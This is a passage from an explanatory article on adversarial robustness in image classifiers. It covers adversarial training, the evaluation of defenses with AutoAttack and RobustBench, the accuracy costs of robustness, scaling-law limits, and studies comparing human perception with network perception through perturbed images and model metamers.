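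The results of this training depend on the strength of the attack and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with large perturbations from the one-step method, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations but had no resistance to projected gradient descent, a stronger attack. When the group trained small networks against the stronger attack, the networks gave every picture the same label, even though they could learn the ordinary task. The group reasoned that a boundary that keeps a safe distance from every picture has to be more complicated than one that only separates the pictures.

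On handwritten digits, their network correctly classified 98.8% of ordinary pictures and 89.3% of pictures altered by the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy dropped sharply soon after the perturbations exceeded the limit used in training.

### Why many other defenses failed

Many defenses seemed to work only because they were tested against weak attacks. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated, made the gradient useless to existing attacks but left the perturbations themselves effective, so an attacker could still succeed by finding them another way.

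Some reported results could not have been right. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defense reported to keep 70% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.7 (ε = 0.7), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. An attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same plain gray, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. The defense had been tested only with the one-step method, which did not find this simple attack.

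Researchers now commonly test defenses with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It combines improved versions of projected gradient descent with a search that needs only the model's outputs, so a defense can't pass just by hiding the gradient. In tests on a large number of published defenses, almost all of the accuracies were lower than originally reported. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its ranking and excludes defenses that only obstruct gradient-based attacks. Even so, the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

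### The best results and what they cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, by Amini and colleagues, classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28% under attacks of up to 8 levels. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. That network has the same basic design and a robust accuracy of about 74%, so the record is nearly the same either way.

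Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. It rose by about 30 percentage points from 2017 to 2024, the year of the newest CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison, although AutoAttack is a harder test than the one Mądry's group used.

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. To separate this cost from differences in design, Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary network of the same design where the accuracy of one was known. The last column of this table covers only those exact matches:

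| Pictures and limit | Robust networks | Average accuracy on ordinary pictures | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost compared with the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column for CIFAR-100 is based on only ten networks, so it is less certain than the others.

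Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can mean many more mistakes. The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, so it gets one picture in 200 wrong, while the most robust one gets about 13 wrong. If ordinary networks owe part of their accuracy to non-robust features, adversarial training should cause some loss, because it teaches a network to ignore those features. A company that faces few attackers might reasonably prefer the ordinary network.

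The CIFAR-10 records also apply only to very small pictures and to attacks that stay within the limit, so the tests do not include stickers or patches.

### Pictures that people also misread

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures of CIFAR-10's classes, and fitted a formula to the results:

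loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. B and E depend on how closely the artificial pictures resemble real ones, so more realistic pictures both speed up progress and lower the final loss.

The group used the formula to plan a larger training run with 300 million artificial pictures, which raised the record for robust accuracy from 71% to 74%. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The record network needed a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion. A better training method could also change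 it.

The group then showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would classify only about 90% of attacked pictures correctly. The perturbation had changed the rest so much that their original labels no longer fitted. For example, people no longer agreed that one picture, originally of a horse, showed a horse. RobustBench still counts "horse" as the only correct answer, so a network that classified pictures exactly as people do would score about 90%. The best network is therefore about 15 points short of human performance, though it is 25 points short of a perfect score.

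However, the comparison favors people. The attack used the network's own gradient, and nobody can compute a gradient for a person. For people, these pictures are therefore transferred attacks, which are usually weaker. For example, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% against perturbations computed on itself, 64.2% against those computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% against those computed on an ordinary network. If someone could search for perturbations directly on people, human accuracy might also be well below 90%.

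### Whether robust networks see more as people do

Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why their pictures did not fool people with unlimited time. Human vision may be more robust than ordinary networks, perhaps because of feedback between its stages. Or people may be vulnerable to perturbations that can't be found using ordinary networks, because those networks differ too much from the brain.

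Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found strong evidence for the second possibility. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 to compute image perturbations, then showed the perturbed images to 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

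The group limited the total size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 30. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, this is about 20 levels out of 255 per value. Random noise of that size does not affect what people see, and perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect. With perturbations from a robust network, people no longer named the original category in about 90% of their answers. When the group aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

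This effect is far larger than in any earlier experiment, but "fooled" may be the wrong word. Because the limit applied to the total change, the search could concentrate that change in one place. For example, it could shift every value in a patch of about 35 by 35 pixels by half the full range, which is enough to draw something new. A person who reports a bird after the search has added visible parts of a bird is arguably describing the picture correctly. The perturbations were also ten times as large as those used to train the most effective network. The experiment does show that the robust network's changes toward "bird" look like a bird to people, while the ordinary network's changes look like noise. People still needed perturbations about twice as large as a similar robust network did.

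*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images that lie on the boundary between a neural network's categories, made in the hope that different people would see different things in them.

Networks can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring differences that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using model metamers, inputs that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural picture or sound. To make one, they recorded the activations that a photograph produced at a chosen layer, then used gradient descent to change random noise until it produced almost the same activations. Every later layer then matches too, so the network gives both inputs the same label. Metamers meet a stricter condition than fooling images,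 which only have to produce a high probability for a class.

People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognize those made from early layers, but their answers for those made from the last layers of ten ordinary networks were close to chance. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. The results were the same for networks that recognize spoken words, where people chose from 793 words, and for networks trained without labels. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognize.

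People recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks much more often than those from standard networks, although still less often than natural pictures. Training with random perturbations of the same size had no such benefit. The improvement was not guaranteed, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, but does not directly teach it to respond to large changes that people notice.

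But networks with higher robust accuracy did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed the picture before shrinking it inside the network, and the other began with filters modeled on the brain's visual cortex. People recognized the metamers from the smoothing version much more easily.

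Adversarial training therefore makes networks more like people in some ways, but raising robust accuracy further may not make them more so. The noise images described earlier fit this pattern. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that the images robust networks accept span fewer dimensions, but most are still unrecognizable to people.

Networks also differ from people in ways that may need other remedies. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people learn from a moving, three-dimensional world and use their vision for many tasks, whereas most classifiers learn one task from still photographs. They cite studies in which larger training sets, training on several tasks and feedback connections each made networks more robust.

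Larger networks and training sets have also narrowed the gap between networks and people on pictures damaged in ordinary ways. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, some networks withstood certain kinds of image noise better than people did by 2023, but people and networks still made systematically different mistakes.
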